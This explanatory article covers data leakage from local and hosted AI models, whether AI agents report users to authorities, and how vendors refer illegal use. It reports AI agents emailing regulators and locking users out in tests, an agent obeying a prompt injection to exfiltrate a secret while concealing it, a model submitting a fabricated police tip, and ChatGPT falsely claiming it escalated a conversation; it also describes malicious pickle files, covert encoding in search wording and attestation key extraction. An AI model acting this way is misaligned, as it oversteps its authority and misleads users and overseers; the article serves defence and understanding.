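A user can be sure that an AI system sends nothing out only if the model runs on a computer with no network connection. If a local agent needs the internet, the user can restrict where it connects and record what it sends, but some leaks would still look like ordinary traffic. With a hosted model, every prompt leaves the user's computer, and the user relies mostly on the vendor to learn what happens to the text afterwards.

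| Set-up | What the user can prove | What the user can make unlikely | What the user has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local model, no network | Nothing leaves while the computer stays offline | A leak after reconnecting, by erasing the computer first | That the connection really is off |
| Local agent with internet access | Which destinations it contacted during a complete recording, and what it sent in readable form | An upload to a destination the user has not approved | The approved destinations, and any content the user cannot decode |
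| Hosted model | Which software receives the prompt, if the service offers attestation (a signed statement from its hardware) and the hardware is sound | Theft of passwords and keys, by leaving them out of prompts | The vendor's promises, or the chip makers and whoever reviewed the software |

### A model on the user's own computer

The weights cannot send anything themselves, because no step in the arithmetic that produces text opens a network connection. As Matsuoka concluded, an isolated model therefore cannot contact its maker even if it has a backdoor. The user can rule out such contact without finding the backdoor's trigger. The risk comes from the code that loads and runs the weights.

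Some of that code can be in the model file. Pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects, stores a list of instructions for rebuilding the object, and Python follows them as it opens the file. These instructions can call almost any Python function, including one that runs shell commands (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025, *PickleBall*). A malicious pickle file could steal passwords before the model produces any output. The safetensors format, which the model-sharing site Hugging Face released in 2022, holds only the values of the weights, so it contains no such instructions.

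Pickle is still common. In March 2025, 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month contained a pickle file, though many also offered a safetensors version. Scanners look for forbidden functions in pickle files, but Kellas and colleagues built two malicious models that got past two leading scanners. PyTorch, the main software library for training models, has a restricted loader that allows only a short list of functions. It refused files from 219 of 1,426 popular pickle-only repositories, which gives developers a reason to turn it off. Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun (2026) showed in *ShadowPickle* that a malicious file can also get past the restricted loader. Choosing safetensors is simpler than relying on either defence.

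A model in a safe format may still come with separate Python code, usually because its design is too new for the standard software. If the user turns on an option called `trust_remote_code`, the loading program downloads this code and runs it with all the user's permissions. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) found custom code in 36,697 of about 2.1 million Hugging Face repositories, or 1.74%. The scanners Hugging Face uses mostly examine model files, not this code. Files that contain no code can also change what an agent does. ControlPlane describes how a doctored tokenizer file, which is used to convert between text and tokens, can alter the tool calls a model writes.

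The program that runs the model may also send out usage data. vLLM, a program for serving models, does this unless the user opts out. The sample record in its documentation lists the graphics card, the type of model and various settings, but no prompts. A similar program sends a signal every 15 minutes when it runs in a Docker container, according to Hugging Face's *Collection of Usage Statistics*. Some traffic from a computer with a local model is therefore normal and isn't a sign of a problem with the weights.

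Disconnecting the computer from the internet deals with all of these risks at once, because the user no longer has to identify everything that might send data out. The user downloads the model, unplugs the network cable, turns off the wifi and then loads the file. Malicious code could still copy the user's documents into a hidden folder, but it could not send them anywhere while the computer stayed offline.

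That protection lasts until someone reconnects the computer. Malicious code could wait until then, much as ZCode kept retrying its failed upload. Someone with very sensitive files can use a separate computer that never goes online, or erase the computer before connecting it. The model's output also needs some care, since a program it wrote offline could open a connection when run on another computer.

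### An agent that needs the network

An agent that searches the web or downloads software can't work offline, but the user can set a firewall to block every destination except those on an allowlist. The agents in *SilentCall* uploaded credentials to online storage, which the firewall would have blocked unless that storage service was on the list. The firewall should run outside the agent's reach, for example on a router, because an agent with shell access might be able to change the rules on its own computer. Matsuoka counts independent control of an agent's powers among the most reliable defences.

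However, an allowlist that permits a site generally permits every account on it. A programming agent usually needs a code-hosting site, and a data thief can open an account on the same site. Grok Build's uploads went to Google's cloud storage, which many harmless programs also use. The firewall would have to decrypt each request to distinguish the user's account from a stranger's.

A decrypting proxy lets a user read the encrypted data an app sends. Rafael (2026), in *I put GitHub Copilot Behind a MITM Proxy. Here's What I found*, used one called mitmproxy to study a programming assistant. The user first tells the app to trust certificates that the proxy issues. The app then encrypts its request to the proxy, which decrypts it, records it, encrypts it again and passes it to the real server. cereblab detected Grok Build's project uploads with the same technique.

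The recording is complete only if all the traffic goes through the proxy. Many desktop apps, including the code editor that Rafael examined, have more than one way to make a web request, and a proxy setting may cover only some of them. The user can set the firewall to block all traffic that bypasses the proxy, so that requests sent another way fail instead of going unnoticed. Some apps also accept only the vendor's own certificate, so the user must either let them send data that the proxy can't read or block that traffic.

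A log of tool calls records the calls a model issued, which may differ from what its answer describes. In *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*, Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a made-up secret and told it not to share the secret with outsiders. When they later asked for a café's opening hours, the agent fetched a web page containing an instruction to send the secret to a "verification" address and not mention doing so. The agent sent the secret, and its answer gave only the opening hours. The secret was visible in the outgoing request.

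But the log leaves out connections that the app makes on its own, such as Grok Build's second channel. It may also record only that the agent ran a script, not what the script sent. Comparing the log with the proxy's recording helps, because a connection that matches no tool call needs another explanation.

### What the recordings miss

An agent can hide data inside a request that the user has allowed. If it can word each web search in 16 equally natural ways, its choice of wording can carry 4 bits. 32 searches could then carry a 128-bit secret key, and each one would look sensible in the log. The allowlist still makes this kind of theft harder, because the thief would have to control an approved site or see the requests it receives. The safest course is to give the agent no access to the key, since nobody can check every wording.

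A clean recording from one week doesn't show that the next week will be clean, because a trigger date may have passed or the vendor may have changed something. A vendor can turn a feature on from its own servers, just as xAI turned Grok Build's uploads off. The proxy and the firewall therefore have to stay in place as long as the agent is in use.

The proxy removes only the encryption that protects the connection. If the app has already encrypted a file for the app's maker to decrypt, as ZCode did, the recording contains an unreadable block of data. The size of the block may still reveal the upload, since a whole project is much larger than a chat message.

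A small unreadable block in outgoing traffic may be harmless, encrypted reasoning from the model. Some vendors promise business customers that they will not store conversations on their servers, but the model may need its earlier reasoning for the next message. According to TechTalks' *The silent data leak hidden inside encrypted reasoning traces* (2026), the server encrypts the reasoning and sends it to the customer's software, which returns it with the next message. The user can't read the block but can check whether it goes back unchanged. If it does, the app has not added any of the user's files to it.

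### Why outside tests cannot clear a hosted model

Two vendors could run the same model with the same settings, but one might delete each prompt after answering it while the other sends a copy to a data broker. Their answers would look the same, so a user could not tell the vendors apart by asking test questions. The user's own network traffic would look the same too, because the copying happens on the vendor's side.

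Planting bait in prompts can still catch some leaks. In *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026), the security company Dragos describes sending two million baited prompts to AI services. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) explains that each prompt contained a unique web address and a fake key to an empty Amazon cloud account. If anyone tried a key, the researchers could tell which prompt it came from.

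Researchers found signs of data theft at three or more providers. A Chinese account of the test, *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026), adds that all three learned of the break-ins from the researchers. At one provider, the thieves took every request the researchers had sent during several short periods, and someone tried some of the keys within hours. The researchers also found a marketplace where the cheapest seller handles each request. Sellers there could turn on logging to read and keep customers' prompts, and those the researchers traced seemed to be individuals on home connections.

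A key planted as bait reveals a leak only when somebody uses it. The test would miss a thief who reads a prompt but ignores the key, or a vendor that quietly stores prompts for training. Rašić (2026), in *OpenRouter and AI supply chain (in)security*, notes that people tried some keys almost at once and others later. A month without alarms is therefore weak evidence that a provider keeps nothing.

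### Retention promises and audits

Zero data retention is a vendor's promise not to routinely store prompts and answers after processing a request. If the vendor breaks the promise, the customer can have grounds for a legal claim, and a large vendor risks its reputation. But the promise doesn't let the customer check whether the vendor is keeping it, and the Dragos test found cases where the zero data retention setting had not protected the data.

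OpenRouter, which passes requests to more than 80 companies that run models, lets customers ask for providers that retain nothing. In *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), OpenRouter announced that it had dropped three providers and withdrawn the zero-retention label from 125 endpoints, some only as a precaution. Rašić calls the setting "sort of a wish, not a hard rule" and says providers have broken their promises.

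In two of the break-ins, some of the stolen requests were marked for zero retention. As *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) puts it, "a privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside". An intruder can copy requests as they arrive, even if the provider deletes them seconds later, so the thefts alone don't show that those providers stored anything.

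MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, said that its security monitoring had copied web addresses from some requests into a log and automatically visited some of them, including addresses from zero-retention requests. It said it had turned this off on the routes it had identified, deleted the addresses, and found no other disclosure of prompts or answers to outsiders. Even without an intruder, part of a prompt can be stored by a system unrelated to training or chat history.

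The promise also covers only the company that makes it. A request sent through a reseller may pass through several companies, each of which can read all of it. Sending it directly to the company that runs the model exposes the text to fewer companies. On OpenRouter, opting out of training excludes providers that train on prompts, but excluding those that store prompts requires a separate setting.

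An outside auditor can examine storage settings, internal logs and staff permissions that customers never see, so a good audit is stronger evidence than a vendor's promise. But it covers only the systems examined, and only for the period of the audit. The vendor could change a setting the next day, and the report would not show it.

Some vendors try to reduce how much customers must take on trust. 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试“私密推理* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes an Anthropic scheme that keeps business customers' data in their own cloud accounts, encrypted with their own keys. Customers then control the stored copy, but the model still needs the readable text while it produces an answer.

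### How attestation works

Confidential computing protects the readable text of a prompt while the model processes it. The processor encrypts part of its memory, called a trusted execution environment, and blocks the rest of the machine and the company's administrators from accessing it. Recent Nvidia graphics chips can extend this protection to the model's calculations.

Attestation lets the user's device check what is running there before it sends anything. Shiina and colleagues describe the usual method:

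1. As the protected machine starts, the hardware records a digital fingerprint of the software and its settings.
2. The hardware signs the fingerprint with a key that only it should have. The chip maker's certificates show that the key is genuine.
3. The user's device checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the one it expects.
4. If they match, the device opens an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected machine, and sends the prompt through it.

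In 2024, Apple introduced a version of this, called Private Cloud Compute, for its phones and computers. A device handles simple AI requests itself and sends harder ones to Apple's servers. Willison (2024) quotes Apple's promise to publish the software image of every version it puts into use. A device will send data only to a server that can prove it is running publicly listed software. To add secret logging, Apple would have to list the altered version where researchers could examine it, or get around the device's check.

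Apple also requires that the servers keep no data after a request, that staff have no special access to a running server, and that an attacker be unable to single out one person's requests. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes an extension of the system to Google's data centres, with chips from Intel, Nvidia and Google. Apple lists the machines there in a ledger that it can add to but cannot secretly alter, and it requires proof from at least two independent vendors for parts that could leak user data.

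A later example is solstone, a small journal app that can run its model on the user's computer or, for people with older machines, on protected servers at Microsoft. *confidential processing* (jer and extro, 2026) explains that the app checks signed evidence from the processor, the startup software and the graphics chip, and rejects firmware below a minimum version. If any check fails, the app sends nothing. The expected fingerprints are part of the open-source app, so the company can't change them without releasing a new version.

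On 25 November 2026, OpenAI, one of the largest vendors, said it had begun testing a similar service with a small group of business customers, according to *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026).

### What attestation leaves to trust

A valid attestation shows which software started, but not what that software does. Shiina and colleagues point out that a protected machine can use the network like any other. If the approved software sends a copy of every prompt to an advertiser, it will still pass the check. The user therefore has to review the code or rely on someone who has. Kerner (2026) reports in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* that the AI company Cohere plans to publish the software behind its protected service for this reason.

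Review has missed serious faults. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, describes three recent cases:

- Phala, a provider that sells only protected computing, suffered a breach on a server that was running in a mode for developers that bypassed the protection.
- At NEAR AI, an attacker used two bugs to run malicious code inside the protected machine between 6 and 8 November. Volunteer reviewers had noticed months earlier that part of the software needed no password, but missed the bugs that made this exploitable.
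- Venice offered encrypted chats, but its own server could replace the key that protected the answers. Four volunteer reviews had missed this, including Miller's.

Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software behind these services. The attestation system at NEAR AI worked as promised, but that did not protect prompts that went through the faulty code.

Shiina and colleagues propose a further safeguard for agents, which often have to send something out. Their system, CORDE, must record the exact contents, the recipient and the reason before any of the user's data leaves the protected machine. The user can read this record later, and the vendor can't secretly delete entries. CORDE added 0.44% to the time an agent took on a set of test tasks. The café agent's leak would appear in the record, but the user might not understand a message in a hidden code.

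A service could instead sign a receipt for each request without special hardware. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) dismisses this as "a statement by the party whose cheating we want to detect". *AEX* (2026), which proposes a system of signed records, concedes that a malicious signer could sign a false one. Hardware attestation avoids that problem, but users must then trust the chip maker's keys and firmware. In Apple's original design, Apple is both the chip maker and the vendor, and Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) objected that Apple effectively owns the attestation keys. Using independent vendors in Google's data centres partly addresses this objection, though Apple still decides which software its devices accept.

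Researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech showed in October 2025 that the hardware can be compromised too. Their attack, *TEE.fail*, captures data using a device placed between the processor and its memory. The device costs about $1,000, according to Unmitigated Risk. SecurityWeek reports that the researchers used the captured data to extract the keys that sign attestations on current Intel and AMD systems. An attacker with such a key can run an AI model outside the protected area and sign a false attestation, which the user's device accepts as proof that the model is inside. Neither Intel nor AMD plans a fix, according to SC Media.

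The attack requires physical access to the server and, according to Schneier (2025) in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, control of the core of its operating system. That rules out most strangers on the internet, but the company that runs the data centre already has both kinds of access. Users of these chips therefore still have to trust that company not to tamper with its machines.

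## Will a model contact the authorities on its own initiative?

In tests, some models have reported wrongdoing to regulators and journalists without being asked. They did so when testers gave them evidence of a serious crime, a tool that could send messages and, usually, a prompt that encouraged them to act on their values. A model in an ordinary chat window has no such tool, so it can accuse the user but cannot report them to anyone. This matters mainly to people who run agents with access to email or a command line.

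### The email from Claude Opus 4

The best-known example is in the system card for Claude Opus 4, the safety report Anthropic published with the model in May 2025. Testers had the model manage information for a simulated pharmaceutical company, and a simulated user asked it a simple, loosely related question. The model went through the files, found evidence that executives were planning to falsify safety data, and sent an email about it before the user could step in.

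The model addressed the email to the US Food and Drug Administration and the health department's inspector general, and copied the financial regulator's whistleblower address and the news organisation ProPublica. It accused the company of planning to hide 55 of 142 serious adverse events, report three deaths as unrelated to the drug, and destroy the original data on 14 November. It offered to provide documents and testimony, and signed itself "AI Assistant, Clinical Data Analyst". Radical Compliance's *Uh-Oh* points out that the tests used fake information and were isolated from the real world, so no regulator received a report about any real company.

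The system prompt had told the model to "act boldly in service of your values" and to follow its conscience even against routine procedures. With subtler prompts, Anthropic saw similar but somewhat less extreme behaviour. When the model had access to a command line, it sometimes also locked users out of systems. Anthropic called such intervention "perhaps appropriate in principle" but warned that it could misfire if an agent had incomplete or misleading information. It advised users to be careful with prompts that encourage a model to take the initiative in ethically doubtful situations.

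The system card also roughly compares Opus 4 with other models. Anthropic used an AI auditor to hold 414 test conversations with each model, and a classifier looked for surprising, high-impact actions that nobody had directly requested. It found 58 for Opus 4, 45 for Claude Sonnet 3.7, 42 for Sonnet 3.5 and 36 for Sonnet 4. These counts cover all drastic actions, not only reports to the authorities. If the conversations were independent, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between Opus 4 and Sonnet 3.7 about 17% of the time, and a gap as large as the one between Opus 4 and Sonnet 3.5 about 9% of the time. This fits Anthropic's statement that the behaviour was not new, though Anthropic also said that Opus 4's actions were often more extreme.

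The counts don't measure how often this happens in ordinary use, because the auditor could invent a system prompt, supply fictional tools and rewind the conversation to try again. Many of its instructions were also designed to provoke bad behaviour.

### The backlash

Sam Bowman, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, described the result on X, and many people took it for a product feature. VentureBeat's *Anthropic faces backlash to Claude 4 Opus behavior* quotes Austin Allred, a co-founder of the coding school Gauntlet AI, asking whether Anthropic had lost its mind. Ben Hyak, a co-founder of the monitoring company Raindrop AI, called the behaviour illegal and said he would never give the model access to his computer.

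Bowman deleted the post and said that the behaviour was not a new feature or possible in normal usage. He said it had appeared in tests where the model had unusually free access to tools and very unusual instructions. In *Claude 4 You*, the blogger thezvi wrote that the behaviour required provocation and tools, and that Anthropic had not intended it. He agreed that the model should not do it, and praised the company for publishing such findings.

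The clarification holds for the chat window but is less reassuring for agents, because many people now routinely give agents command-line access, and a company might write "take initiative" in a system prompt without thinking of whistleblowing.

### SnitchBench

The developer Theo Browne built a test called SnitchBench to find out whether other companies' models would do the same. It gives a model fake evidence of fraud and either an email tool or a command line, then counts how often the model contacts the government or the media. The test uses each tool with and without a prompt instruction to act boldly, which makes four combinations.

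Willison (2025), in *Recreating Theo's SnitchBench with LLM*, repeated the exercise with his own software and concluded that the problem was less specific to Claude than people had assumed. In one set of results he discusses, from a scenario with email and the bold prompt, the rate of contacting the government was 77.8%. A log he posted as simonw (2025) shows that a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro received a clinical trial summary, marked strictly confidential, from an invented firm called Veridian Healthcare.

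In Browne's chart as of July 2025, xAI's Grok 4 contacted the government in 100% of runs and the media in 80%, according to Neowin's *Grok 4 will always snitch on you and email the feds*. OpenAI's o4-mini and xAI's Grok 3 mini were among the least likely to report. The two xAI models were near opposite ends of the chart, so knowing the vendor is not enough to predict whether an agent will report suspected wrongdoing.

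"Always" in the headline is too strong. Grok 4 reported every time in a scenario built to provoke a report, and a perfect score can come from only a few runs. Ten reports in ten runs, for example, would be compatible with a true rate as low as 74%. SnitchBench and the Opus 4 example also both used a drug company hiding harm to patients, which is an extremely clear case for whistleblowing. The rates might be much lower for a builder who pays some workers in cash.

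### What makes an agent more likely to report

A later study, *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (Agrawal, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), staged many kinds of misconduct and recorded whether agents disclosed it to outsiders without the user's instruction or knowledge. The rate of disclosure differed greatly between model families, and it rose substantially when the system prompt nudged the agent to act morally.

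Agents also reported less often when their assigned task was more complex, and when they had more tools and a detailed workflow to follow. One plausible explanation is that an agent with little to do except read incriminating files and send email treats reporting as its task. If so, tests that provide only an inbox and a folder of evidence overstate how often agents would report in real work, where they usually have other things to do. This explanation also suggests that someone who runs an agent could, as a precaution, describe the job in detail and say where it should send concerns.

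In October 2025, Anthropic tried out Petri, its open-source tool for automated audits, and found that some models tried to report companies for plainly harmless acts, such as putting sugar in candy or releasing clean water into the ocean. The company suggested that the models were responding to how the story was told more than to any actual harm. If so, a memo that reads like a cover-up might be enough to prompt a report, even if it describes nothing harmful.

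### A false tip that reached real police

On 18 July 2026, a Claude model sent a tip about an unsolved murder to a real police force during a test. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page described a murder in Philadelphia and had a form for tips. The model filled in and submitted the form as one of these tasks, not because it had discovered a crime.

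*Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026) reports that Claude wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description in the area". The page contained no description of the killer. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) adds that Anthropic's instructions forbade actions including logging in, making purchases and entering personal data, but not submitting forms.

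Anthropic told the police about the tip on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent it. The police found it in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to them. They still objected to the delay and said that technology companies must prevent their systems from submitting false information. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists the case under sensitive forms that Claude should not have submitted, and says that the real-world impact of all the cases the company had found was minimal. Anthropic has turned off live internet access for its internal tests until it trusts its monitoring.

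No user was involved, and nothing suggests that the model was trying to enforce the law. But the case shows that an agent needs only a web form and a loosely worded task to contact the police, and that it may make up what it tells them.

### What vendors tell their models to do

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published rules that discourage models from reporting people on their own initiative. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which the company uses in training, discusses almost exactly the situation in the Opus 4 test. An agent finds evidence that an operator, meaning a business that builds on the model, is running a huge financial fraud that will harm thousands of people. The document concedes that the case for intervening "seems compelling" and then gives four reasons for caution:

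- The model often has little context. It may not know about an innocent explanation, or that others are already investigating.
- It cannot always check claims, take time to reflect or ask a colleague, and someone may be deceiving it in order to provoke a harmful intervention.
- Many copies of the model run at once, so one mistake can recur across many conversations.
- A series of plausible steps can lead to a conclusion that would be harmful to act on.

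The model should therefore keep to conventional behaviour. If it has to depart from what the operator or user wants, it should choose the most cautious option, such as raising concerns or declining to continue, preferably before starting the task. The document leaves some room for independent action when the evidence is overwhelming and the stakes are extremely high, but it never states that this includes emailing the police. These passages date from January 2026 and were still on the company's website at the end of May.

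OpenAI's Model Spec, the corresponding document for its models, is more categorical. Its 2025 text bars a model from pursuing goals beyond those in its instructions and the document itself. It specifically forbids acting as an enforcer of laws or morality, for example through whistleblowing or vigilantism.

Rules like these influence training but do not guarantee how a model will behave, and Anthropic warns in the preface to its constitution that Claude may not always live up to it. Someone who runs an agent can get a firmer guarantee by configuring the harness to leave out the email tool or require approval for every outgoing message.

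### Should a model report a serious crime?

People who favour reporting argue that it could prevent serious harm. In the Opus 4 scenario, patients would have died, and the model might have been the only party outside the conspiracy that had seen the files. They also argue that a company that wants to commit fraud needs employees to carry it out, and some employees refuse or tell someone. Replacing those employees with agents that never report anything removes that check.

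The disagreement can be put as a comparison of expected benefit and harm. Let *p* be the probability that the crime is real, *B* the extra good that a true report does compared with a milder response, and *C* the harm of a false report. Reporting is worthwhile if

$$pB > (1-p)C \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{C}{B+C}$$

If a true report does nine times as much good as a false one does harm, the model should report once the probability that its report is true exceeds 10%. Supporters can argue that a true report does enormous good when lives are at stake, so even moderately strong evidence should be enough.

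Opponents reply that *p* is lower than it looks from inside one conversation. In both the Opus 4 example and SnitchBench, the evidence was convincing but the crime did not exist. Novelists, fraud trainers and security testers write such documents too. *p* would also fall once people knew that agents report what they read, because anyone with a grudge could plant a forged memo in a rival's files to get the rival's agent to call the police.

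They also expect *C* to be large. O'Reilly's *Whistle Blowing Models* focuses less on catastrophic misuse than on false positives, and argues that these would harm curious and unconventional people. Users would also lose trust. Hyak's reaction shows how quickly a user may decide to keep an agent away from private files, and most of those users have committed no crime. The usual reply is that people still confide in accountants and therapists, who have to report certain things in many countries. But those duties are written down and apply to the whole profession, whereas SnitchBench found that an agent's behaviour depends on which model it runs.

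It is harder to say whether a milder response would work nearly as well. Raising a concern with the user does little harm if the user is innocent, but it would warn a criminal, and the executives in the Opus 4 scenario were about to destroy the evidence. Refusing to continue keeps the model from helping but leaves the crime undiscovered.

The law does not clearly provide for such a report either. Whistleblower laws generally protect people from retaliation by their employers, and a model is not an employee. It cannot testify under oath, although the Opus 4 email offered testimony. Nobody can prosecute a model for a false accusation, and it is unclear whether the vendor or the business that wrote the prompt would be responsible for one. Police do accept anonymous tips and can check the documents themselves, but this gives them more work, and a model that runs in millions of conversations could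 send far more bad tips than any person.

One compromise is to give reports an authorised route. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026) proposes a procedure in which an institution first decides whether an event counts as protected whistleblowing or as an unauthorised disclosure of secrets. If the report is protected, the institution replaces the whistleblower's name with a pseudonym and keeps the real name in a vault that only designated investigators can open. The report starts at a set level in a hierarchy of channels. It may move up from the lowest level if the matter is urgent or the people there fail to act in time.

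This would deal with much of the missing context, since a person who knows the business would look at the evidence before any outsider did. It also fits Agrawal and colleagues' finding that agents with other obvious options report to outsiders less. It would work badly in a small firm where the owner commits the fraud and reads the reports. For now, the sugar and clean-water cases are a good reason to stop a model from going straight to the police, but not to stop it from alerting a person.

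### When a chatbot says that it has reported someone

A chatbot may tell a user that it has reported the conversation to the police or alerted its maker. The statement alone is no evidence that it did, because a report would require a tool call that the harness carried out. A model can write the statement without making a tool call, and the web has plenty of text in which moderators or support workers say they have escalated a case.

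Over three weeks, ChatGPT convinced Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter, that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics with alarming consequences for internet security. When he realised in May 2025 that it was nonsense, he wanted OpenAI to know what had happened. ChatGPT told him that it would escalate the conversation for review by OpenAI, and later assured him repeatedly that it had flagged it.

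Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, analysed the transcript that autumn. When he asked OpenAI about these assurances, it confirmed that ChatGPT could not file such reports. Adler had worked there for four years and knew that the chatbot's claim was probably false, but he said ChatGPT was so insistent that he wondered whether it had gained the ability since he left. A user without his background had little chance of knowing that the claim was false.

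A false claim of this kind can lead someone who has asked for help to stop looking for it, believing that the company's staff are coming. It can also leave someone who typed a dark joke waiting all night for the police.

A chatbot's assurance that nobody will ever see a conversation is no more reliable, because the chatbot cannot observe systems such as the vendor's classifiers and review staff. Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, notes that Anthropic voluntarily reported two conversations to police within six weeks in 2026. The user of an agent can look for an outgoing message in the log of tool calls and check whether it went through, but with a hosted chatbot, only the vendor knows whether anyone has passed a conversation on.

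## How does a vendor find and refer suspected illegal use?

Software scans conversations for signs of trouble, trained staff read what it flags, and the vendor may tell the police if someone other than the user seems to be in imminent danger. A report the vendor chooses to make is called a referral. OpenAI and Anthropic report child sexual abuse material (CSAM) through a separate channel, whether or not anyone seems to be in immediate danger. Those reports go to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a US organisation that passes them on to the police.

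### From a flag to the police

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), a statement from 28 April, sets out the process:

1. Automated systems analyse what users write and how they behave. They include classifiers, reasoning models (language models that work through a problem before answering), hash matching and blocklists.
2. Trained staff read the flagged material along with the surrounding conversation, and look for patterns in the user's behaviour over time.
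3. The staff dismiss the case or give it low priority, ban the user, or pass the case on for a deeper investigation.
4. Investigators assess the overall risk using structured criteria. Only a limited number of cases get this far.
5. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

Staff read the context because software can detect a worrying phrase without identifying the user's intent. If someone asks how long a poison takes to work, earlier messages may show that they are writing a detective novel, or that they are angry with a particular person.

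A ban and a referral have different thresholds. OpenAI can ban someone for breaking its rules on violence without thinking that an attack is likely, and it says that most enforcement involves only the company and the user. A ban may cover the person's other accounts, and OpenAI also tries to stop them from opening new ones, but they can appeal.

OpenAI's criteria for a referral are flexible. A plan that named a target, a weapon and a date would be the clearest case, but OpenAI does not require all three, since a dangerous person may not tell a chatbot all of them. This flexibility lets staff act on a vague but frightening conversation, but makes it harder for users to predict what would lead to a referral. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases.

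OpenAI also forbids nonviolent illegal activity, but its stated threshold for going to the police concerns harm to other people. Someone who asks ChatGPT how to hide income from the tax office could lose their account, but OpenAI does not say in the statement whether it would tell the tax office.

### Known images and new ones

Hash matching finds copies of images already identified as child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Companies use perceptual hashes for this, which stay similar as long as the picture looks similar. A cryptographic hash would miss a resized copy, because it changes completely if a single pixel changes.

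Meta's PDQ, one of the tools listed in OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*, a guide for developers, turns each picture into 256 bits. The software then counts the positions at which the new picture's hash differs from one on the list:

$$d(h,k)=\sum_{i=1}^{256}|h_i-k_i|$$

Here *h<sub>i</sub>* and *k<sub>i</sub>* are the bits at position *i* in the two hashes. The hashes of two unrelated pictures would differ at roughly 128 positions. A company might count two hashes as a match if they differ at 31 or fewer. A lower limit would produce fewer false matches but miss more cropped or edited copies.

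Unlike hash matching, a classifier can detect new images and requests made in words, because it has learned general patterns from labelled examples. But its score is only an estimate, and a parent's photo of a child in the bath might get a high one. Google's Content Safety API, another tool in the guide, uses a classifier to prioritise images and videos for human review.

According to *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025), OpenAI matches uploads against hashes from its own child safety team and from Thorn, an organisation that builds child protection tools. It also runs Thorn's classifier on uploads to look for new child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Some users upload CSAM and ask for a detailed description, or include it in a fictional role-play, so other classifiers take the context into account. Human experts review a case only after a classifier flags possible abuse.

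OpenAI reports all CSAM, including requests to generate it, to NCMEC's CyberTipline and bans the accounts. It also bans people who try to get sexual stories about minors, and reports them if apparent CSAM is involved. OpenAI says a report may include information about the user and the child, and the illegal content itself. If the abuse seems to be continuing, staff investigate further and send a supplementary report for priority handling.

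It is hard to measure how well the detection works. OpenAI points out that US law prohibits testing a model with CSAM, even simulated CSAM. The company released a new detection tool on 16 November 2026, which it announced in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*.

### Why people have to read the flags

Truly dangerous conversations are probably so rare that even a very accurate classifier would flag mostly harmless ones. The following illustration uses invented numbers. In a billion conversations, 100 are truly dangerous. A classifier catches 99% of those and wrongly flags only 0.01% of the rest. The share of its flags that are correct is:

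$$\frac{\pi s}{\pi s+(1-\pi)f}\approx\frac{99}{99+100{,}000}\approx 0.1\%$$

*π* is the share of conversations that are dangerous (1 in 10 million), *s* is the share of dangerous conversations that the classifier catches, and *f* is the share of harmless ones that it wrongly flags. If the vendor sent every flagged conversation to the police, about a thousand would be harmless for each dangerous one.

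Now suppose that reviewers read all the flagged conversations and judge 95% of them correctly. The last row adds a second review that is just as accurate:

| Stage | Dangerous | Harmless | Share that is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 100 | 999,999,900 | 1 in 10 million |
| After the classifier | 99 | About 100,000 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| After the first review | 94 | About 5,000 | About 1 in 54 |
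| After a second review | 89 | About 250 | About 1 in 4 |

The first review removes 95,000 false alarms, but most of the remaining cases are still false alarms, so the vendor has good reason to investigate further before calling the police. Each stage also misses some of the 100 dangerous cases, 11 in total.

The second review would probably help less than the table suggests. The calculation assumes the reviewers' mistakes are unrelated, but both read the same text, so a novelist's realistic murder plot might fool both. The second reviewer would need new information, such as the user's other conversations.

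The first review would also take about 8,300 hours at five minutes per flag. For half of its flags to be correct without human review, the classifier could wrongly flag no more than about 1 in 10 million harmless conversations, a thousandth of the rate in the example.

The result depends heavily on how common dangerous conversations are. If 10,000 of the billion conversations were dangerous, about 65% of the cases left after the first review would be real. Nobody outside the companies knows the true values for this calculation, and even a vendor may not know how many dangerous conversations its classifier has missed.

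### What OpenAI changed after August 2025

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published eight months before the April statement, described a shorter version of the process. A small team reviewed the conversations of users who seemed to be planning to harm others. The team could ban accounts, and OpenAI said it "may" refer a case to the police if it involved an imminent threat of serious physical harm to someone else.

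The news site heise online asked whether OpenAI scans every chat, including those of subscribers who have opted out of training, and whether it contacts the police where the user lives or where the company is based. Its article, *OpenAI reads ChatGPT in case of doubt with*, reported no answer. In the April statement, OpenAI says that its detection works "at scale", but doesn't say whether it covers every chat. As for which police OpenAI contacts, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) describes one case in which the company gave information about a Brazilian user to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil's justice ministry.

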